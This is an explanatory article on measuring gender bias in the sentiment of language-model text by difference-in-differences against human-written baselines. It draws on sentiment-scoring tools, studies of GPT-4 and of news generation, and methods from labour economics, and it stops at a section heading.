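# Difference-in-differences as a measure of gender bias in language models against a human-written baseline

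## What does a gap in sentiment between sentences about women and men show?

A language model may write more positively about women than about men, or the reverse, and so may people. Difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effects of laws and programmes, offers a way to separate the model's own bias from the gap already present in human writing. An analyst measures how much more positive a model's sentences about women are than its sentences about men, then subtracts the same gap measured in human-written text. The result may reflect the model's own bias, but its reliability depends on the texts, the tool that scores their sentiment, and how the analyst decides whom each sentence is about.

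### Text, scores and labels

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, based on the text so far. A program picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers shape those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. They usually then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and answers in a certain manner. Because of the randomness in picking each piece, the same prompt can produce different text each time, so a study of tone needs many texts per prompt.

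A sentiment scorer is an automatic tool that gives a sentence a number, its sentiment score, for how positive or negative the wording is. One common scorer, VADER, uses a word list and a set of rules. Kim, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Relationships between numerical score and free text comments in student evaluations*, applied it to students' comments on their lecturers at an Australian university. They describe a list of just over 7,500 entries, each with a value between −4 and +4, such as 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". VADER adds up the values in a sentence, adjusts for things like capital letters, exclamation marks and hedges, and rescales the total to between −1 and +1.

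NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment*, a page of examples for a Python language toolkit, lists a score of 0.4404 for "The book was good" and 0.3832 for "The book was kind of good". In the first sentence, only "good" has a value, which is 1.9. The squeezing formula turns a total of x into x / √(x² + 15), so the score is 1.9 / √18.61, or 0.44. In the second sentence, "kind of" lowers the 1.9 by about 0.29 before the formula is applied.

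Pronouns have no value in the list, so "She was good" and "He was good" also both get 0.44. "She was great" gets 0.62. For each source, either people or a particular model, the gap is the mean score of the female-related sentences minus the mean score of the male-related sentences. A positive gap means warmer wording about women. A text containing only "She was great" and "He was good" would have a gap of 0.62 − 0.44, or +0.18.

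Analysts classify sentences as female-related or male-related by pronouns, by gendered nouns such as "wife" and "king", or by first names. Some sentences contain no such words ("The engineer was brilliant") and some refer to both genders ("She thanked him"), so any rule leaves sentences out or mislabels a few. Men and women may also appear at different rates. In the human-written news examined in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), male pronouns were 1.71 times as frequent as female ones. Such an imbalance does not in itself distort the sentiment gap, because the gap compares averages, and having more sentences about men need not raise or lower their average.

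### A raw gap: GPT-4 as a student

In *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Huang (2024) measured the tone of teacher evaluations written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each prompt asked for a short evaluation of a university instructor from a student's perspective. The instructor was either Mary Woods, described as female, or John Woods, described as male, and taught one of six subjects. Huang ran each of the twelve prompts 30 times, which produced 360 evaluations.

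For each subject, Huang extracted the adjectives and picked the ten most distinctive of the women's evaluations and the ten most distinctive of the men's. Huang then scored those words, rather than whole sentences, with TextBlob, which also gives scores from −1 to +1.

| Subject | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.260 | 0.130 | +0.130 |
| Psychology | 0.235 | 0.108 | +0.127 |
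| Computer science | 0.228 | 0.129 | +0.099 |
| Education | 0.130 | 0.053 | +0.077 |
| Economics | 0.263 | 0.218 | +0.045 |
| Foreign languages | 0.188 | 0.202 | −0.014 |

In engineering, the women's score was double the men's. Huang also reports a p-value of 0.038 for the difference between the six subject scores for women and the six for men, not for the engineering result alone. If the two groups had the same average, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100.

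The engineering figure looks less dramatic alongside the word lists. The men's list includes "admirable", "intellectual" and "exemplary", but also neutral words such as "online" and "same". The women's list includes "great", "outstanding" and "supportive". Because Huang chose the words for being distinctive, the lists mostly leave out praise that the two sets of evaluations shared, so a gap of 0.130 between the lists could exist alongside a much smaller gap between the full evaluations. Single words also lose their context. Huang read the 23 engineering sentences that contained "admirable" or "available" and found one criticism, of a woman whose reviewer wished she had made learning materials available earlier.

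Still, suppose the gap is real and would also appear in whole evaluations. The prompts differed only in the instructor's name and gender, so GPT-4's wording changed with gender. Huang collected no human evaluations, so there is no way to tell from this study whether it changed more than students' wording would. If real students' comments on engineering instructors, scored in the same way, also had a gap of +0.130, GPT-4's gap would match theirs exactly. If the students' gap were +0.200, GPT-4 would be *less* favourable to women than students are, despite its positive gap. If it were −0.020, GPT-4's tilt towards women, relative to students, would be 0.150.

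It is hard to say which of these is nearest the truth, because the evidence on human evaluations conflicts. Fernandez and Yetter (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis of Teaching Evaluations*, scored over 8 million comments from the website RateMyProfessors and found sentiment 2% lower for female instructors. But Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same website in which men had higher numerical ratings while comments about women seemed more positive. In their own Australian data, ratings favoured the majority gender in a faculty, and 82% of the engineering lecturers were men. Topic also matters. *Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors* sorted five-star reviews into 43 topics and found that positivity varied with the professor's gender in 37 of them.

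On balance, this makes it plausible that GPT-4's tilt in engineering was in the opposite direction to the human one. But it doesn't provide a number to subtract, because Fernandez and Yetter's 2% comes from full comments about many subjects, while Huang's 0.130 comes from twenty adjectives.

### Where a gap can come from

The most innocent explanation for a gap is that the sentences describe different events. A sentence about a woman who won a prize scores higher than one about a man who lost a lawsuit, even if the writer was fair to both. Huang's bare prompts limited this effect, but a model that summarises the news or writes about real people reports events, and their tone affects the sentiment of its sentences.

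Writers' habits are another source of a sentiment gap. Hoyle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, studied the adjectives and verbs used with gendered nouns in 3.5 million digitised books. Positive adjectives for women referred to their bodies more often than positive adjectives for men did, but the overall sentiment of language about women and men did not differ significantly. A strong habit can therefore leave no gap, because a sentiment score reflects only that "beautiful" and "brave" are both compliments.

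A model that learns to predict human writing will pick up habits like these, though not always at the same strength. In the news study with the pronoun counts, the ratio of male to female pronouns was around 15% higher in text from the LLaMA models than in the human texts, 3% higher in text from Mistral 7B, and 7.5% lower in text from Falcon 7B. According to the study, the models may simply have written more generic "he"s. Sentiment could shift in the same way, though these figures only measure pronouns.

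Training can make the gap in a model's sentences differ from the gap in the text it learned from. Fitting the text may exaggerate or flatten a pattern, and later rounds of training may change it further. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers mark down anything that sounds dismissive of women, the model may end up more complimentary about women than the text it learned from, even if nobody planned this. Difference-in-differences is meant to measure the part of the gap that comes from training.

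Finally, the sentiment scorer can produce a gap by itself if it gives higher scores to the compliments women usually receive than to equally warm ones men usually receive.

### The human baseline

The human baseline is a set of human-written texts. The analyst subtracts its sentiment gap from the model's to try to remove the part that comes from events and from inherited writing habits. These influences appear in both gaps and cancel if people and the model wrote about the same things and the model learned its habits from people who write like those in the baseline. Both conditions are hard to meet, and product reviews, for example, would be a poor baseline for a model's obituaries.

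*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a gender gap. It measures agency instead of sentiment, by taking the percentage of sentences that present a person as taking charge and subtracting the percentage that present the person as caring or helpful. The gap is the score for men minus the score for women, so a positive number means more agency for men. In professor reviews, the gap was 1.86 points in human text and 6.57 in ChatGPT's. In biographies, it was 10.12 in human text and 8.49 in ChatGPT's.

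ChatGPT's gap is 4.71 points above the human baseline for reviews and 1.63 points below the one for biographies, although its biographies look worse than its reviews in the raw numbers. Two other models of the time, Mistral and Llama 3, also exceeded the human baseline for reviews, by about 8.1 and 11.5 points. Falling below the baseline does not make ChatGPT's biographies even-handed, since they still favoured men by 8.49 points, only somewhat less than the human biographies did.

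### A method from labour economics

Economists have long subtracted one difference from another, most famously in a study of fast-food restaurants. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. Standard theory predicted that employers would cut jobs. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again about eight months after it. Pennsylvania's minimum wage stayed the same. The table shows the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-timer as half.

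| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Employment in New Jersey's restaurants barely changed, rising by an average of 0.59 workers each. But 1992 was a bad year for the region, and Pennsylvania's restaurants lost an average of 2.16 workers each. Card and Krueger used Pennsylvania's loss to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the new law. Relative to that estimate, New Jersey gained 0.59 − (−2.16), or about 2.75 workers per restaurant (the paper reports 2.76, calculated before rounding).

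The comparison relies on Pennsylvania to show how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the law. Card and Krueger checked this using New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more, which the law hardly affected. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, close to the 2.28 that Pennsylvania's restaurants lost in the corresponding calculation.

The result remained contested. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* re-examined the question using payroll records from 230 restaurants and found that employment changes varied three times as much in Card and Krueger's telephone data as in the payrolls. This objection to the measurements would apply to any difference-in-differences, because subtracting averages does not correct bad data.

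For language models, human text is the "before" period and model text is the "after" period. Sentences about women correspond to New Jersey and sentences about men to Pennsylvania. The change in tone from human to model text for men is an estimate of the change expected for women if the model treated both alike. If model text is more positive than human text by the same amount for women and men, the difference-in-differences is zero.

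The measure uses the same arithmetic as Card and Krueger's study, but their causal argument needs separate support here. New Jersey passed a law and Pennsylvania did not, whereas the same model writes about both women and men, so neither gender is a comparison group unaffected by the model. Card and Krueger also compared the same restaurants in February and November, but human text is not an earlier version of the model's text.

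A model-specific "preference" is a tilt in tone towards one gender beyond the tilt in the human baseline. The term describes a statistical pattern in text and doesn't imply that the model wants or likes anything. If people write slightly less warmly about women than about men, with a gap of −0.05, a model with no gap has a preference of +0.05 for women. A model that reproduces the human gap has a preference of zero, although its sentences about women are still less warm than its sentences about men.

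## How is the difference-in-differences calculated from four sets of sentences?

The calculation uses the average sentiment scores of four sets of sentences, called cells: human-written sentences about men, human-written sentences about women, and the model's sentences about each. The subtraction is simple. Most of the work, and most of the room for disagreement, is in deciding which sentences go into each cell and how much weight each sentence gets.

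### Filling the cells

The analyst first collects human-written documents and has the model write about the same subjects. *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024) used 8,629 news articles from The New York Times and Reuters. The researchers gave each headline to seven language models, in most cases with an instruction to use it as the title of a news article. They chose recent articles, dated December 2022 to April 2023, so that none of the models would have trained on them. A model that has memorised an article may repeat its wording, and its gender gap would then match the human gap simply because the text is the same.

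Another option is to give the model the opening of a human sentence. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) took the first few words of sentences from Wikipedia, such as "On February 4, 2009, Debbie Allen was", and had models continue them. The original sentences served as the human baseline. The gender comparison used only sentences about male and female actors. Otherwise, a difference in tone could have come from profession, for example if most of the men were soldiers and most of the women were nurses. An opening that includes a name also settles whom the text is about, which a headline leaves open.

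The analyst then splits every document into sentences, using the same program for both sources, and labels each sentence by gender. Fang and colleagues used a list of 20 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "nieces", and 20 male ones. They assigned each sentence to the gender with more words in it and discarded ties and sentences with no gendered words. One of their examples mentions a novelist's "harsh treatment of some of the women in his life". The full sentence has three male words and one female word, so it is labelled male-related, and "harsh" counts towards the tone of writing about men. A stricter rule would discard every sentence that mentions both genders, including this one, leaving fewer sentences that are more clearly about one gender.

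Either rule can discard a lot of text. When Dhamala and colleagues used openings about professions instead of named people, they could classify only 6.57% of the texts as male or female. In healthcare and medicine, a simple count of gendered words classified 19 of the 1,173 Wikipedia texts as female and 3 as male, which is too few male texts for a reliable average.

The results should therefore include the share of discarded sentences, separately for people and for the model. If the model often writes "the nurse" where people write "she", the model's female cell loses sentences of a kind that the human cell keeps, and the two averages no longer describe comparable text. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, faced a similar problem when they used difference-in-differences on scores from a detector of AI-written text. They excluded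 documents shorter than 200 characters because the detector was unreliable on them, but the share of posts that were long enough changed by different amounts in the groups of communities they were comparing. That alone could shift the average scores, so they measured the shift and adjusted for it.

Next, the sentiment scorer gives every remaining sentence a number. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" before this step so that the names could not affect the scores. They also sorted the scores into three classes, with 0.5 and above as positive, −0.5 and below as negative, and everything between as neutral. An analyst can use the share of positive sentences instead of the average score, but this loses information. With these cut-offs, "She was good", at 0.44, is neutral and "She was great", at 0.62, is positive. A model that changed "fine" to "good" in thousands of sentences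 might not change the share. The average score reflects such changes, so it is usually the better choice.

### Subtracting twice

Suppose that the four averages come out as follows. The numbers are invented, and the later calculations use them again.

| | Men | Women | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| Model text | 0.22 | 0.31 | +0.09 |
| Change from human to model | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.05 |

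People wrote slightly more positively about women than about men, and so did the model, by a wider margin. As a formula, the difference-in-differences (DiD) is:

DiD = (model female − model male) − (human female − human male)

Here that is (0.31 − 0.22) − (0.14 − 0.10) = 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05.

Subtracting in the other order gives the same answer. The model's sentences about women score 0.17 higher than the human ones, and its sentences about men score 0.12 higher. The difference is again 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05. Card and Krueger used this order in their minimum-wage study.

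On a scale from −1 to +1, changing "She was good" to "She was great" raises the score by 0.18. An average rise of 0.05 is what would result if the model made that change in a little over a quarter of its sentences about women and changed nothing else. Readers may or may not notice a difference of this size.

Fang and colleagues followed nearly the same steps but calculated the final score differently. For each pair of articles, they measured the change in average sentiment from the human version to the model's, separately for women and for men. They took the size of the larger change, ignoring its direction, and averaged these values over all pairs. A single pair with the averages in the table would score 0.17. A pair in which the model raised sentiment by 0.17 for both women and men would also score 0.17, although its DiD would be zero.

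If the model is 0.14 warmer than the journalist in one article and 0.14 colder in the next, the average size of the change is 0.14, but the average change is zero. ChatGPT's score of 0.1399 in this study ignores direction, so it shows that the model's tone often differed from the journalists', but not whether it favoured either gender. A DiD keeps the signs, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

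### The same calculation as a regression

Analysts often get the DiD from a regression, a standard method for describing how an outcome varies with other quantities. The equation for the score S of one sentence is:

S = b0 + b1 Female + b2 Model + b3 (Female × Model) + error

"Female" is 1 for a female-related sentence and 0 for a male-related one. "Model" is 1 if the model wrote the sentence and 0 if a person did. Their product is 1 only for the model's sentences about women. The error is the difference between the sentence's own score and the average for its cell. Putting in the zeros and ones gives the average of each cell:

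| Cell | Average in the equation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human, male | b0 | 0.10 |
| Human, female | b0 + b1 | 0.14 |
| Model, male | b0 + b2 | 0.22 |
| Model, female | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | 0.31 |

The average score for human sentences about men is b0, or 0.10. The human gap is b1, or 0.04. The model's sentences about men are more positive than people's by b2, or 0.12. The sum of these three, 0.26, is what the model's sentences about women would score on average if the model had raised scores for both genders equally. They actually average 0.31, so b3 is 0.05.

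The coefficient b3 always equals the DiD. The model's gap is (b0 + b1 + b2 + b3) − (b0 + b2), or b1 + b3, and the human gap is b1. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap leaves b3. The match is exact because ordinary regression minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is smallest when the fitted value for each set of sentences is that set's average score, and four coefficients are just enough to reproduce all four averages.

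b1 is the gender gap in the human text, not the overall effect of gender in the data, because human text is coded 0. If the analyst coded human text as 1 instead, b1 would be the model's gap, 0.09, and b3 would be −0.05. The data would be the same, but a reader who did not know the coding would conclude that the model favoured men.

Analysts may use a regression because software reports a standard error for b3, the typical size of its chance error, and because they can add variables such as the topic of the article. With topic in the equation, b3 compares sentences on similar topics and may no longer equal the simple subtraction. If it fell from 0.05 to 0.01, most of the original figure would have come from differences in topic. But 0.01 isn't always the better estimate, because a model might favour women by placing them in happier stories, and adjusting for topic would hide this.

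The simple version, with two groups and two sources, is equivalent to the form with two groups and two periods. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a guide for economists, describes that form as well understood but says that practice can become ad hoc beyond it. With text, though, even the simple version depends heavily on how the analyst forms the four averages.

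### Why all four averages matter

Very different models can have a DiD of +0.05. In each row below, the human averages are still 0.10 for men and 0.14 for women, and the model's gap is 0.09.

| Model's tone compared with people's | Model, men | Model, women | Change for men | Change for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer about both | 0.22 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Warmer about women only | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.05 |
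| Colder about men only | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Colder about both | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The DiD alone cannot distinguish the model in the first row, which writes about men more warmly than people do, from the model in the third row, which writes about them more coldly. Someone worried that a model disparages men would want to know which of the two it is.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) provides a real example with a different measure and baseline. Its researchers had a model write essays about the subjects of biographies, using either a neutral prompt or a deliberately biased one, and scored how far the essays presented people as taking charge. With the neutral prompt, the average was 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women. With the biased prompt, it was 0.631 for men and 0.288 for women. The gap (women minus men) went from −0.019 to −0.343, so the DiD is −0.324. The DiD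 alone doesn't show how much each group's average changed. Here, the women's average fell by about half, while the men's rose by a small amount that could easily be due to chance.

The four averages also show whether the result depends on measuring gaps by subtraction. In the running example, women's average is 1.40 times men's in human text (0.14 / 0.10) and 1.41 times men's in model text (0.31 / 0.22), so the gap is almost the same when measured as a ratio. Multiplying every human score by 2.2 would give 0.22 for men and 0.308 for women, for a DiD of 0.048. A model that is more effusive about everyone by the same factor could therefore produce nearly all of the +0.05.

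When comparing differences, the choice to subtract or divide can determine whether an effect varies between groups, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains for medical research. Ratios don't suit sentiment scores, because averages can be zero or negative. But equal differences in score don't always represent equal differences in warmth either. VADER's formula compresses high totals, so the first "good" in a sentence adds 0.44 and the second adds only 0.26. If a model adds the same compliment to every sentence, the scores rise less where the human text was already warm.

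Some patterns hold however the scale is stretched or squeezed. If the model is warmer about women and unchanged about men, as in the second row of the table, it has moved towards women on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The direction of the change in the third row is equally safe. In the first and last rows, both averages moved in the same direction, so a different scale could shrink the DiD to nothing or even reverse it. Garcia Marques (2014) makes the broader statistical point that the entire pattern of averages decides whether an interaction, the quantity b3 measures, has a clear interpretation. The larger the overall shifts are relative to the interaction, the more carefully it must be interpreted. In the running example, the model's general rise in warmth is more than twice the DiD, so the +0.05 is ambiguous.

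Reporting the four averages takes only one small table. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical papers, describes a similar layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two risk factors so that readers can assess the interaction in more than one way. For sentiment, the table should also give the number of sentences and documents in each cell, because an average doesn't show whether it came from 3 texts or 3,000.

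### Counting sentences or counting documents

The simplest average gives every sentence equal weight, so an article with 80 usable sentences counts eight times as much as an article with 10. Alternatively, the analyst can average within each article and then across articles, which gives each article equal weight.

Suppose the running example came from 50 headlines. Ten led to long profiles, each with 40 sentences about women and 40 about men in both the human and model versions. The other 40 led to short reports, each with 5 sentences about women and 5 about men in both versions. The human gap is 0.04 in every article, but the model's gap differs between profiles and reports.

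| | Articles | Sentences per gender, per article | Human gap | Model gap | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long profiles | 10 | 40 | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Short reports | 40 | 5 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The profiles contain 400 of the model's 600 sentences about women and 400 of its 600 about men. Weighting by sentence gives (400 × 0.10 − 200 × 0.05) / 600, or +0.05. Weighting by article gives (10 × 0.10 − 40 × 0.05) / 50, or −0.02. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the model is found to favour women more than human writers do or slightly less.

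Both numbers are correct. The +0.05 describes the average sentence, which matters to someone who wants to know the tone of all the text a model has produced. The −0.02 describes the average article, which matters more to someone who wants to know what a model tends to write when a user asks for an article. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same choice in medicine, where researchers often assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In the paper's invented trial, the treatment has an effect of 5 in three groups of 10 people each and an effect of 1 in three groups of 100 each. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every group counts equally.

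They also warn about a popular kind of regression, the mixed-effects model with a random intercept, which would allow each document its own general level of warmth. Analysts use it because sentences from the same document resemble each other. But it sets the weights automatically, based partly on how strong that resemblance is. When effects differ between large and small groups, its estimate can match neither the average per person nor the average per group. An analyst who switches to it for technical reasons may therefore estimate a different quantity without noticing.

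For judging a model, equal weight per document seems a better default than equal weight per sentence, because human and model articles differ in length. The newspaper articles that Fang and colleagues collected averaged 675 words, while ChatGPT's versions averaged 292 and those of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, averaged 208. With equal weight per sentence, if a journalist wrote 3,000 words for one headline and the model wrote its usual 300, that headline would dominate the human gap and hardly affect the model's. The subtraction would then compare different mixtures of stories.

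Limiting how much any one source can contribute has a similar effect. Ibrahim and Zaki scored at most 100 posts and 100 comments per Reddit community per month, so that busy communities would not outweigh quiet ones. In the example above, taking 5 random sentences per gender from each article would give a DiD of about −0.02, the same as weighting by article. The result would have more chance error, though, because most of the profiles' sentences would go unused.

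The choice of weights often makes little difference. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* shows that, for a difference between averages, the two kinds of weighting give different results only if the effect varies with group size. Calculating the DiD separately for long and short articles is therefore a useful check. However, the result does not fully apply to text, because everyone in a hospital gets the same treatment in those trials, whereas a single article usually mentions both women and men, in proportions that vary between articles.

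### Pooling the text or matching the headlines

Those proportions can produce a nonzero DiD even when neither the journalist nor the model treats women and men differently within a story. For example, with two headlines, one about an award and one about a criminal trial, every sentence in the award story might score 0.40 and every sentence in the trial story −0.20, whoever wrote it and whomever it is about.

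| | Award story: women / men | Trial story: women / men | Average for women | Average for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentences | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Model sentences | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the analyst pools the sentences, the human gap is 0.36, because most of the journalist's sentences about women are in the happy story. The model's gap is zero, so the DiD is −0.36, which looks like a strong bias towards men. But averaging the separate DiDs for the two headlines gives zero. Pooling distorts the DiD in this way when the gender imbalance varies between stories and the model doesn't reproduce that variation.

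The pooled figure reflects a real change, since the model's text no longer links women with good news. But most people who ask whether a model writes more warmly about one gender want to compare how it describes men and women in similar events, and matching by headline comes closer to that.

Matching reduces the usable data because a headline has a DiD only if both versions contain sentences about women and sentences about men. Fang and colleagues could compare the tone of sentences about women for only 741 of their 8,629 headlines (9%) with LLaMA-7B, and for 1,457 (17%) with Cohere's model, which had the most. A DiD for each headline would also need sentences about men in both versions, so it could use no more headlines than this and would probably use fewer.

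Their overall scores use many more pairs, such as 5,105 for Grover, a model built to write news. Only 1,081 of Grover's articles had a score for women to compare with the original, so most of those pairs seem to have compared only the sentences about men. Such pairs are acceptable for a measure that takes the larger of two changes, but a DiD can't use them.

The remaining headlines are also unrepresentative. A report on a women's football match may not mention any men, in which case its headline is excluded no matter how warmly or coldly the model wrote about the players. Stories that include both genders in both versions are likely to be longer and more often about families or mixed groups. The excluded headlines also differ between models, so a fair comparison of two models should use only the headlines that remain for both.

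Having the model write several articles per headline and combining them helps fill the model's cells, but it can't fill a gap in the one human article. Another compromise is to group headlines by subject, such as arts, health or sport, and calculate one DiD per group. This loses hardly any text but removes less of the problem, since an award and a trial could both be in the arts pages. A regression can instead include a separate starting level for each headline. It would correctly give zero in the award and trial example, and it can make some use of headlines with an empty cell. However, it gives more influence to headlines with well-filled cells, so its weights are again neither per sentence nor per document.

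The choice of labelling rule, weights and matching can reverse the sign of the result, so an analyst who tries several combinations could pick the one that gives the result they prefer. It is safer to make these choices before scoring any text, and to publish the results of the main alternatives alongside the chosen figure. If matching by headline gives +0.05 and pooling gives −0.02, readers should see both, along with the number of headlines used for each.

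## What must hold before the result can be called the model's own preference?

In the running example, the difference-in-differences was +0.05. Calling this the model's own preference is a claim about its cause. That claim depends on a comparison with what the same model would have written if it had no preference, and nobody has that text.

### The parallel-trends assumption

Economists deal with missing comparisons of this kind by assuming parallel trends. Card and Krueger assumed that employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania would have changed by the same amount without the new law. For text, the assumption is that a model with no gender preference of its own would shift sentiment, relative to human text, by the same amount for women and men, whether that amount is large or small.

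Let H be the score of a human sentence, M the score of a sentence from the actual model, and N the score of a sentence from a neutral version of that model. E is the expected value, the average over all the text a source would produce rather than just the sample.

E[N | women] − E[H | women] = E[N | men] − E[H | men]

The actual model's preference is the amount by which it departs from the neutral version for women, minus the same departure for men. Adding and subtracting the neutral averages in the formula for the DiD gives:

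DiD = preference + (neutral shift for women − neutral shift for men)

Under parallel trends, a neutral version would change women's and men's scores by the same amount, so the bracketed term is zero and the DiD equals the preference. If a neutral version would instead have raised scores by 0.15 for women and 0.12 for men, 0.03 of the +0.05 DiD would not be due to preference.

Shahn (2023) gives this derivation for policies that affect everyone, in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*. In Shahn's example, a state raises its minimum wage, and the question is whether the quality of life of men and women changed by different amounts. There is no unaffected group, so the effect on either sex cannot be estimated, but the difference between the two effects still can be. Language models fit this design better than Card and Krueger's, because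 the same model writes about both genders. Shahn calls the assumption "extremely strong and untestable", though no stronger or weaker than the usual one about treated and untreated groups.

Shahn and Hatfield (2024), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, discuss a study of childhood immunisation before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study compared countries with high and low health coverage and credited high coverage with preventing a 1.14% fall in immunisation. The pandemic struck both groups, so on one reading the figure is the difference between its effects on them and doesn't show the size of either effect, a limit that also applies to a DiD for text.

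Here, a model is neutral if it preserves the human gap. A reader might instead call a model neutral only if it described the same events in the same way for both genders. If the human gap of 0.04 came entirely from writers' habits, such a model would have no gap, so the running example's full gap of 0.09 would count as a tilt towards women. The DiD is still 0.05, because a model that is neutral in this second sense would close the human gap, which violates parallel trends by −0.04. Before choosing the method, an analyst therefore has to decide whether habits inherited from human writers count as the model's own.

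### Why earlier periods cannot help

Economists usually use earlier data to judge whether the parallel trends assumption is plausible. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which only some states expanded. If insurance coverage had moved in parallel in both groups of states for years before the expansion, it is more plausible that it would have continued to do so without the expansion.

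Language models have no such history. Comparing human texts from 1990 and 2010 would show how human writing changed, not how a neutral model would differ from it. Earlier versions of the model don't help either, since they may have preferences too. Comparing a model before and after its final rounds of training would only show how those rounds changed the gap.

Losing this check matters, but less than it seems, because the check is weaker than its popularity suggests. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. A study of whether bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller would pass the check and still reach the wrong conclusion. Roth and colleagues also show that if the check would catch a steady difference in trends only half the time, that difference will produce a false finding about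 half the time, instead of the usual 5%.

### When women and men appear in different stories

In the previous section, pooling an award story and a trial story produced a misleading DiD of −0.36. The reverse can also happen. Suppose every sentence about an award scores 0.5 and every sentence about a crime scores −0.3, for both genders and both sources. Human writers split their sentences evenly between the two topics for both women and men. The model does the same for men, but 70% of its sentences about women are about awards.

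| | Award share, women | Award share, men | Average, women | Average, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model text | 70% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.10 | +0.16 |

The DiD is +0.16, although neither source describes women and men differently within a topic.

Whether this is bias depends on who chose the topics. If the prompts only asked for a news story about a named person, the model chose happier stories for women, and a reader who cares about how models portray women would want to count the 0.16. If the analyst supplied the headlines and gave the model more award headlines about women than the human sample contained, the 0.16 comes from confounding, meaning that a difference other than the model's treatment of gender distorts the comparison. Refusals are an intermediate case. If the model declined to write about crimes involving women, award stories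 would make up more of the remaining texts. The refusals would be real model behaviour, but they wouldn't show that the model describes women more warmly.

Adjusting for topic means calculating a DiD within each topic and averaging the results. Here it gives zero, whether the topics came from the headlines or the model. That is the right correction for badly matched headlines, but it hides the model's own choice of topics. Roth and colleagues call this problem "bad control" and warn that adjusting for something the treatment can change may introduce bias. Adjusting for the headline's topic avoids this problem because that topic was fixed before the model wrote anything, but the model can change the topic of the finished story. A sensible report would adjust for the headline's topic and show separately how the model distributed women and men across the topics of the finished stories.

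Economists face the same problem when they survey different people before and after an event. In *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023), Sant'Anna and Xu discuss a study of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales, based on surveys from 1996 to 2002. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than those who came online later. Spending per internet user could fall because the newcomers were less willing to pay for music, which would make Napster look more harmful than it was. Sant'Anna and Xu propose comparing an estimate that allows the mix of people to change with one that assumes it is constant. A large difference is evidence that the change in mix matters. The estimate that allows for change is less precise, so it is not always the better choice.

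When people judge men's and women's stories, differences between the stories can explain much of the raw gap in verdicts. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, studied 33,421 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. The researchers then used language models to pair men's posts with women's posts about similar situations. They found no significant difference with the strictest matching, but with looser matching men were 6 percentage points more likely to receive a negative verdict.

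People then rated the similarity of 100 of the looser pairs. The difference was 3 points among the pairs rated similar (95% confidence interval −10 to 16) and 30 points among the rest, so most of the apparent bias came from pairs that did not really match. A broad topic label such as "crime" could cause the same problem, since it covers both shoplifting and murder. But the paper's title is stronger than this part of the evidence, because the looser matching used only 6% of the men's posts and the interval for the similar pairs leaves room for a moderate bias in either direction. Posts about friendship and relationships also showed a small but significant difference against men.

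Topic can affect the DiD even when the model reproduces the human mix of topics exactly. Suppose the model raises sentiment by 0.20 in arts stories and by 0.10 in sports stories, for both genders. In both the human and the model text, 60% of sentences about women and 40% of sentences about men are in arts stories, and the rest are in sports stories. The average rise is then 0.16 for women and 0.14 for men. The DiD is +0.02, only because the model raises sentiment more in arts stories. Adjusting for topic corrects this too, provided each topic has sentences about both genders from both sources. If the model never writes about women's sport, no adjustment can supply the gender comparison for that topic.

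### How VADER's formula changes the gap

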